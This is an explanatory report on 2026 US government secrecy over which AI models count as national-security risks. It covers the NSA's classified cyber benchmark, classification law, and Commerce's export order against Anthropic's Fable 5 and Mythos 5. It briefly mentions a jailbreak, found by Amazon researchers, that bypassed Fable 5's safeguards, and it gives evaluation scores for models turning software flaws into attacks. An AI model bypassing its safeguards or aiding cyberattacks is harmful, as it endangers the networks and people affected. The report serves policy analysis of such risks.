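# Government secrecy about which AI models are national-security risks, and what an unclassified explanation would need to contain

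## What is secret, and what the labels mean

In 2026 the United States government began to treat certain AI models, and one company that builds them, as national-security risks. Much of the official worry was about hacking, because frontier models (the most capable models of their time) had become good at finding weaknesses in software. Officials used three labels. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, decides which models are "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department put two models made by Anthropic under export control in June. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic itself a supply chain risk.

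As of December 2026 the public cannot check the NSA's decisions, because the test behind them is secret. President Trump ordered that secrecy in *Executive Order 14409* (White House, 2026), which calls for "a classified benchmarking process" to measure what models can do in cyber operations. The administration has also withheld the framework under which developers voluntarily give the government early access to covered models. On 30 October the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) refused to release any of the 30 records it had found on the subject, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Five senators had asked in August for an unclassified explanation of how models come to count as risks, with a classified annex only if necessary.

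"Classified" has two meanings in this dispute that are easy to confuse. Classifying a model as a risk means putting it in a category, as export lawyers do when they "classify" a product by assigning it to a numbered control list. Classifying information means making it secret. A government can do either without the other. It can publicly name a model as dangerous, or keep test results secret for a model it considers harmless. "Designation" is the clearer word for putting a model in a category.

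### The rules for making information secret

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), signed by President Obama, still sets the rules for government secrecy. In August 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, named the order as the source of the current rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. They concern who the official is, whose information it is, what it is about and what harm its release would do.

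Only an "original classification authority" may make something secret for the first time. The President, the Vice President, and agency heads and officials whom the President designates have this power, and they can delegate it in writing to subordinates with a continuing need for it. Everyone who holds it must take yearly training, which includes how to avoid classifying too much. Staff who repeat or summarise secret material don't need this power because they copy the existing marking onto the new document. Once an authorised official has classified a test score, every later memo that repeats the score is classified too.

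The government must also own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. This condition matters more for AI than for most weapons, because private companies build frontier models with their own money. The NSA can classify its own test questions and the scores it obtains. On a plain reading, it cannot classify a developer's model, or the developer's own tests of the same abilities, just because they are dangerous. Lawyers could argue about whether a model comes under government control when its developer hands it over for review. Government contractors who produce something they believe needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

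Executive Order 13526 allows information to be classified only if it concerns one of eight listed topics. Three of them could plausibly cover a test of hacking ability: intelligence methods and cryptology, scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems. Executive Order 14409 does not identify the topic the administration relies on.

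The official must also conclude that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe that damage. The severity of the expected damage determines the classification level. Top Secret is for "exceptionally grave damage", Secret for "serious damage", and Confidential for "damage". Bot Mutiny quotes ONCD's October letter as referring to "grave damage", which matches none of the three definitions.

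Officials must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether to classify it, and must choose the lower level if the doubt is only about the level. Outsiders can do little to enforce these rules. The President who wrote the first one added that it creates no right that a court could review.

Officials may not classify information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of material that needs no protection. The ban on classifying information to restrain competition looks relevant to AI. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy about the framework favours the big companies that have read it, and points out that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. But a secret rule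 that helps large companies breaks the ban only if officials made it secret for that reason, and their motive is hard to prove when the documents are secret.

The classifying official must also set a date or event at which secrecy ends, and nothing may stay classified indefinitely. If no earlier date is possible, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. Under the default, a test score classified in 2026 would become public in 2036, when the model tested will be mainly of historical interest.

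People who lawfully hold classified information may challenge its status, and the agency must provide an impartial review and protect them from retribution. They could include a developer's cleared employee who has seen the NSA's assessment. Members of the public can ask for a declassification review. Appeals go to a panel of senior officials whose rulings bind every agency unless the President overturns them. The panel has a large backlog. ISOO put the panel's docket at over 1,200 cases in August 2026, more than half of them there because an agency had missed its own deadline.

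### Four kinds of information that the public cannot see

Classified information is one kind of non-public information, and the kinds differ in practice by who can lift the secrecy. Only an official with declassification authority, the appeals panel or the President can declassify information. The NSA's benchmark is classified.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is not secret in the legal sense, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to handle it with care. Personal records and some technical data are common examples. An official cannot make a document CUI just because they would prefer to keep it private, since an existing rule must require its protection. ISOO (2026) treated CUI and classified information as separate categories in its March guidance on using AI tools with sensitive material.

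Other documents are unclassified but unpublished, and the officials in charge could usually release them at any time. The framework seemed to be in this position in August. Nothing in Executive Order 14409 makes it classified, and a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) spoke of it as unclassified but declined to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details.

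Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of the law's exemptions applies. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework's text on 7 August in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). ONCD replied in October, invoking Exemption 1, which covers classified information. Either someone classified all or part of the document after the White House official spoke in August, or the official spoke imprecisely about a document that already had classified passages. Officials may classify a record even after a FOIA request has arrived, but they must do so document by document, and the agency head, the deputy head or a designated senior official must take part or direct the work.

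A company's confidential information is a separate category because the secret belongs to the company. It includes model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), unreleased products and customer lists. The company may publish this information whenever it likes, but the government has to protect what it receives in confidence. Under Executive Order 14409, models that developers hand over are subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms. ONCD relied on this kind of secrecy in October when it withheld 28 records, nearly all emails, that told AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a covered model before its release. It argued that the names came from confidential customer lists.

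A single page can be in several categories at once. ONCD withheld the trusted-partner emails as classified, as protected by a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and as commercially confidential. It withheld the framework on the first two grounds and under an exemption that covers presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. When several grounds are cited together, an outsider cannot tell which sentences would harm national security if released and which would only reveal a policy debate.

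### What a classified annex is

A classified annex is a separate secret part of a document whose main text anyone can read. When classified information is a small portion of an otherwise unclassified document, the classifying official must put it in this kind of addendum "whenever practicable", or else prepare a version at the lowest possible level of secrecy.

The agency that writes a classified document must mark which portions are classified, and at what level, and which are not. The document must also identify the official who classified it, give a date for declassification, and include a short reason that cites one of the eight topics eligible for classification. An agency may omit any of these details that would itself reveal a secret, and the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) can temporarily waive the requirement to mark portions.

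In an invented example, a drafter writes a two-page finding about one model. The sentences that give the model's name, the date, the deciding official and the legal authority might be unclassified, while those that describe the hacking tasks and the model's scores might be Secret. The drafter moves the Secret sentences into an annex and replaces them with a neutral one, such as "the model exceeded the threshold". Any reader can then learn what the government decided, and a reader with a security clearance can also learn how close the result was. The weakness of this method is that the rules set no minimum for the public part, so an agency can comply with a main text that explains nothing.

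FOIA has a similar principle, under which an agency must release the parts of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. ONCD maintains that none of its 60 pages, including the seven-page framework, contains anything separable. That is a strong claim about a document that explains to companies how to take part in a voluntary programme, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on it by early November. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

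### The three labels and the agencies behind them

A frontier model is "covered" if the NSA's Director finds that its cyber capability is above a set level. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Taking part is voluntary, and Executive Order 14409 rules out using this process as a licence requirement.

A company needs the Commerce Department's permission to send an export-controlled model abroad or, in some cases, to show it to foreigners in the United States. In June, Commerce imposed this control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, its publicly available version. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog examines the order as a use of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country.

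"Supply chain risk" is a label for a supplier or its products that lets the government exclude them from its purchases on security grounds. The Pentagon applied it to Anthropic as a company, so it does not indicate how any one model scored on a test.

The secrecy also differs by label. Outsiders cannot see the threshold for covered frontier models. The June export order may not have had a threshold at all. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed limit.

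Six bodies come up repeatedly in these cases:

- The NSA runs the secret side of model testing, and its Director makes the decision on covered models. Its deputy director would not say in August which companies take part, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks. The NSA's Director consults its head about covered models.
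- The Treasury shares responsibility for the benchmark and the framework, and leads a clearinghouse that collects software flaws and coordinates their repair.
- Commerce controls exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security. Its standards institute, NIST, advises on the benchmark.
- The Pentagon buys AI for the armed forces and is the NSA's parent department. It has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.
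- ONCD is the White House office for cyber policy. The NSA's Director consults its head too, and it answered the FOIA request for itself, Commerce, the Treasury and the White House science office.

The NSA's Director does not have to consult Commerce or the Treasury before deciding on a covered model, and Commerce can restrict a model under export law without a finding from the NSA. The Pentagon has labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, but the NSA, which is part of the same department, has been using Anthropic's models. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June. The dispute over that label was already under way by then.

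### Timeline, June to October 2026

- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June: Commerce restricts foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 24 June: News breaks that parts of the NSA have lost access to Mythos 5.
- 1 July: News breaks that Commerce is lifting its controls on both models.
- 3 August: The White House announces that the framework is complete but does not publish it. Five senators ask for an unclassified explanation.
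- 7 August: Protect Democracy requests the framework under FOIA.
- 1 September: Protect Democracy sues ONCD and three other agencies for the records.
- 30 October: ONCD withholds all 30 records in full.

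## How the NSA decides which models are covered frontier models

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, at fewer than 400 words, is the main public text on how a model becomes a covered frontier model. President Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after turning down an earlier draft hours before the planned ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences between the versions. The signed order cut the time the government could have a model before outside partners received it from up to 90 days to up to 30, and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the two were "practically the same document".

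### The steps in section 3

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build a secret test and a voluntary programme around it. They had to consult ONCD, the President's science adviser and, through the head of NIST, the Commerce Department.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. This one measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The agencies also had to set the threshold for covered models.

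The order is less clear about who applies the threshold to a particular model. The clause on determining the threshold is immediately followed by the sentence "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", in consultation with ONCD, the science adviser, CISA's head and other Pentagon officials. Read strictly, this means the Director sets the threshold. The usual reading, which DiMolfetta shares, is that the Director decides which models meet it. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) contains a third reading, in which the Director decides when to share test results. The usual reading makes the most practical sense because otherwise no particular official would be responsible for individual models. The only other passage about individual models refers to developers engaging "the Federal Government".

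The voluntary programme lets a developer ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can offer the 30-day access, under terms that also guard against leaks by insiders. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together.

Those 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long the partners then have it before the public does. David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the May draft, said in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) that the shorter period would let companies comply without delaying releases. The review can avoid causing delays only if companies hand models over while they are still preparing the launch. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies in August to share models as close to public release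 as possible, which leaves less launch work to do during the review.

The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It gives only two purposes, to promote "secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Before the order, Anthropic ran a similar scheme by itself, holding back the first version of Mythos from the public and giving a preview to 150 organisations working on cyber defence. The government now has a part in the choice. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the programme could create a tiered market in which some companies get the most capable models before their competitors. In August it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a partner.

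Although the covered label is partly a warning, Trump also told CISA, in section 2 of the order, to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

| Step | Who acts | Does the order make it secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Building the benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Yes |
| Setting the threshold | The same three agencies, or the NSA's Director on a strict reading | Not expressly, though it depends on the secret benchmark |
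| Designating a model | The NSA's Director, after consultation | No |
| Sharing assessments with developers and researchers | Not stated | Officials share them "as appropriate" |
| Giving the government early access | The developer, if it chooses | No, but confidentiality terms protect the developer |
| Choosing trusted partners | The developer and the government together | No |

Section 3 of the order uses the word "classified" once, to describe the benchmarking process. The order does not require officials to keep the name of a covered model or a partner secret, so withholding those names is a separate decision. The order also implies that some results will leave the government. Researchers without security clearances could receive only an unclassified version of an assessment, so unless someone writes one, officials can share the results only with people who have clearances.

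### What a developer can do about a designation

Trump issued the order under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" without citing a specific statute. A president can direct federal agencies on that basis, but imposing duties on private companies generally requires an act of Congress, which helps explain why the programme is voluntary.

The clause against turning this process into a licence requirement, section 3(c), applies only to what section 3 authorises. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, against two Anthropic models ten days after Trump signed.

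The order does not require the NSA to tell a developer that its model has been designated, give reasons or hear an appeal. The developer's best opportunity to argue against a designation is earlier, when it can talk to the government about a model under development, but it may not be allowed to see the threshold. Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, although it usually can when federal agencies set standards.

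Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. For example, if the NSA's Director designated a model without consulting CISA, the developer could not sue for breach of the order.

A company might still be able to contest the "covered frontier model" label under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows challenges to final actions by federal agencies. But courts generally ask whether an action has legal consequences, and the government could argue that the label has none because it leads only to an invitation that the company may decline. The company would have a better case if another agency later relied on the label to deny it a contract or licence, because it could then challenge the denial.

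Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." His reading of the text is correct. A designation known only to the NSA and the developer does the developer little harm, but one that customers or procurement officers learn about could do a great deal, and the developer could not point to a published standard in its defence.

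### What is known of the practice

The Congressional Research Service noted in its July analysis that the order never defines "covered frontier model". The framework was supposed to define it. According to people briefed by officials on 4 August, the framework describes a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

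The order's test is a measured level of hacking ability, whereas the reported definition has no numerical threshold and is not limited to hacking. The government may use both, with the framework describing roughly which companies should come forward and the benchmark determining which models are covered. But a month later companies were still unsure how to approach the government, who would review their models and what counted as covered. One person told Axios that the definition amounted to the government assuming that developers know a new frontier model when they build one.

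The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. The order doesn't contain this exclusion either, and refers only to "AI models". Officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to The Daily Signal. For now, the NSA could apparently find that an open model exceeds the threshold, but its developer would have no programme to join. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them, because it depends on companies that want to cooperate with Washington.

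The Congressional Research Service also found that the order provides no new money and leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical work of building a benchmark, and with what resources. It warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would attract attackers. Under the framework's reported terms, which partly address this concern, the government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log everyone who did.

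The NSA wants more than the programme offers. Tim Kosiba, its deputy director, said at a conference in August, "We want access to all the models". DiMolfetta noted that "access" could range from using a model through its developer's own service to testing an unreleased one, and that Kosiba's remarks did not establish that developers had begun handing over models under the programme.

The NSA, for which Kosiba was speaking, decides which models are dangerously good at hacking and is also a keen user of such models. The New York Times has reported that it uses a version of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. In a national security memorandum of 5 June, Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff. Because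 a designation triggers the request for early access, the NSA has some reason to prefer a low threshold. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has affected its decisions.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government had already tried a staged release before the benchmark was due. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that ONCD and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The NSA's Director must consult both offices about covered models, but neither office can designate one.

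OpenAI began a limited preview the next day with around 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participants. According to Quartz (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's public statement, which Fortune (2026) quoted, referred only to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI merely sent a list. Altman's memo is probably more accurate, because he had little reason to exaggerate the government's control to his own staff.

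The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre inside NIST, then examined the model, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI set the general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", saying "No such permission is required or granted".

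The official seems to have been legally correct, since no published rule stopped OpenAI from launching on 26 June. But OpenAI waited, even though it said it preferred not to stagger releases. It had just seen the Commerce Department's export order force Anthropic to withdraw its newest models.

The release of GPT-5.6 is weak evidence about the NSA's own procedure because it came over three weeks before the deadline for the benchmark. It does show how the sequence in section 3 (government first, then partners, then everyone) can work when the government picks the model informally.

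### Whether CAISI lost its role

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 weeks after reports that the White House had restricted the centre. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, but his letter relies on the Journal's story and adds no evidence. In November an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), went further and said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

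That description is too broad, because NIST's list of announcements includes assessments of three Chinese models that came out after the reported pause: GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. The centre has also issued guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on evaluation methods that is open for comment until February 2027.

The assessment of Kimi K3, which CAISI (2026) wrote with the UK's AI Security Institute and released on 23 July, gives detailed results on hacking ability. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 turned none of them into an attack that runs the attacker's own code, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best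 American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers explained that the exercise was easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders and its builders had deliberately left a way through.

The pause, if it happened as reported, may have covered only American models. Every newly released model in the centre's assessments on NIST's list since June is Chinese. But the centre published little about individual American models before June either. The listed assessments from its first year as CAISI concern DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and the listed joint pre-release test dates from when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute. The Congressional Research Service noted that NIST's previous testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. So the public may have lost fewer reports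 than the headlines imply, and some of the secrecy about American models predates the order.

CAISI's standing has fallen. It never had the power to designate models, and section 3 does not mention it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April, and that Commerce took details of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website in May. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

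Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear this will let political appointees soften the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

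Other bodies may also come to share in these decisions. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton oversees the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

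### Should the NSA both set and apply the standard?

Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's Director has too much power, because the same official sets the standard and judges models against it. Liu writes that nobody can catch errors without a qualified outsider checking the work. A badly designed task could make a harmless model look dangerous or a dangerous one look harmless.

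Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which are nonprofit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Candidates such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The assessors would act as intermediaries between the developer and the agencies, which would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, works similarly. Separately, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

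The order divides the power a little more than Liu suggests. The Treasury and CISA share responsibility for building the benchmark, and the Director must consult three officials outside the Pentagon before deciding. There is also a case for giving the job to the people who know most about hacking, and even Senator Budd, who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, praised the NSA's expertise. Many regulators both write and apply standards, which is usually tolerable because they publish the standards, take comments on them and let companies appeal. The lack of these checks in the NSA's procedure is a stronger objection than the combination of roles.

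Outside assessors would fix only part of this. They could catch technical mistakes, but their reports would presumably be classified too, so the public would learn nothing more. They have no stake in the developers' success, but several of them work for the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department. Liu counts these existing relationships as an advantage because they would make the scheme quick to set up, but a developer disputing a designation might doubt the assessors' independence. The assessors would also need time, and a 30-day review leaves little.

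The proposal on trusted partners is easier to defend. Criteria based on function, such as running a power grid or maintaining widely used software, would reveal nothing about the benchmark or any model's score. They would also let a rejected company see why it did not qualify.

### Can a voluntary programme bind in practice?

The order sets no penalty for declining to take part. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that decline may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners. Ropes & Gray wrote that once most large developers take part in a voluntary scheme, customers and courts may start to treat it as the normal standard of care.

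Procurement could create this pressure without any change to the order. A contracting officer could favour suppliers that had been through the review, or ask bidders whether they had. CAISI already has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI systems that agencies buy, though that agreement predates the order. Trump's June memorandum works against this pressure by encouraging agencies to buy from a diverse group of suppliers. The procurement argument is a reasonable prediction, but no case has been documented so far. Neither law firm pointed to a company that had lost a contract for declining a review.

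There is better evidence of pressure from export law. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after Commerce showed that it could drive a rival's models off the market. A source told Axios that companies cooperate with the framework to stay in the government's "good graces". The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how the action against Anthropic affects companies' willingness to comply with the order. This doesn't prove that OpenAI acted out of fear, since it also had its own reasons to be careful with a strong hacking model. But a company deciding whether to refuse a request must consider everything the government could do next, including actions outside section 3, which section 3(c) does not limit.

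Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of companies were present when officials presented the framework, and that smaller and open-source labs worry it will entrench the large closed-model companies. These labs face little direct pressure to join, but they would be at a disadvantage if customers came to see government review as a mark of quality that only their bigger competitors could obtain.

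The Congressional Research Service raised the opposite worry, that the programme may constrain developers too little. Major developers could decline to take part, officials could draw the criteria too narrowly, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. It said Congress could keep the voluntary approach or require tests of certain models before release. A law requiring tests would need to define which models it covered, whereas Trump's order leaves that to a secret benchmark.

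## The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June the Commerce Department used a compulsory power to impose controls on two Anthropic models that had been released three days earlier. It did so in a private letter to the company, and lifted the controls 18 days later in another private letter. Much of what the public knows comes from copies of the letters that reached the press and from Anthropic's statements.

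### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's existing preview scheme for defenders.

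*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who recalled that the company had notified the government of the upcoming release several times without hearing an objection. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, cites a person close to the company who said the government had also helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. No official has confirmed this on the record.

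The events leading to the order began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

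At 1 p.m. on 12 June, by the company's account, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes the central demand, which was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or giving it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The term covers people inside the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone.

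Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let the company give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100 American institutions. Anthropic was still reconnecting them on 27 June. Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and it returned on 1 July.

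### The law that Commerce relied on

Even specialists had to guess at the order's legal basis for four days, until Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* correctly identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but discussed a power in it that concerns weapons of mass destruction, whereas Lutnick had cited different provisions.

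The 2018 act is the main law on exporting "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security carries it out through the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau usually changes those rules in public, but it can also privately send one company an "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a named export. It has often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule. Privacy makes sense in those cases because an announcement could warn the buyer, but Lutnick's letter to Anthropic named no such buyer.

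Lutnick cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analysed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that provision before.

Commerce may not have met a condition of this provision, which covers technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" (as reproduced by LegalFix). Under that subsection of the U.S. Code, technologies are identified through a continuing process that includes the Defense, Energy and State departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. According to S&P Global (2026), he reasoned that is-informed letters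 do not require the sign-offs that licence applications do. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but it doesn't explain how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came to be identified technologies, and no published account of the letter mentions an earlier finding that they were.

The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets the bureau require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will end up with the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using the provision to restrict every foreigner in every country. The government could answer that a ban limited to a few countries is easy to evade, since a user in Beijing can appear to be in Toronto. Lutnick did not make that argument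 in the letter, or say which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

The bigger legal question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, approached it by asking whether the government wanted to control the model's weights, its answers, or any use of it.

Export law fits a model's weights best. Someone who copies them to a computer abroad has the whole model and can run it unsupervised, so sending them out of the country is much like sending a blueprint. Under the deemed-export rule, letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco handle them could also count as an export. Customers never receive the weights. They send questions to a model running on a server they don't control and get answers back. A control on weights alone would therefore have left the public service running and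 mainly affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

In January 2025, under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it stifled innovation, so by June 2026 Commerce had no published standard to apply to Anthropic.

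A model's answers do reach the customer, and Rozenshtein thought that some of them, such as help with a cyberattack, could arguably count as controlled "technology." The regulations define that term to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. But most requests to Fable 5 have nothing to do with attacks. This theory would support blocking the dangerous answers, which the safeguards were already meant to do, and would support a complete ban only if the safeguards don't work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* made the simpler objection that Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and did not mention individual answers or the controlled items they might help someone build.

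The remaining theory, that merely using the model is an export, conflicts with Commerce's own past statements. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown noted that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. According to the Harvard essay, the bureau also explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can, with enough effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

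Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, using the model becomes harder to distinguish from acquiring it. The comparison with object code weakens this argument, though, because the regulations don't treat object code as released just because someone could laboriously copy it.

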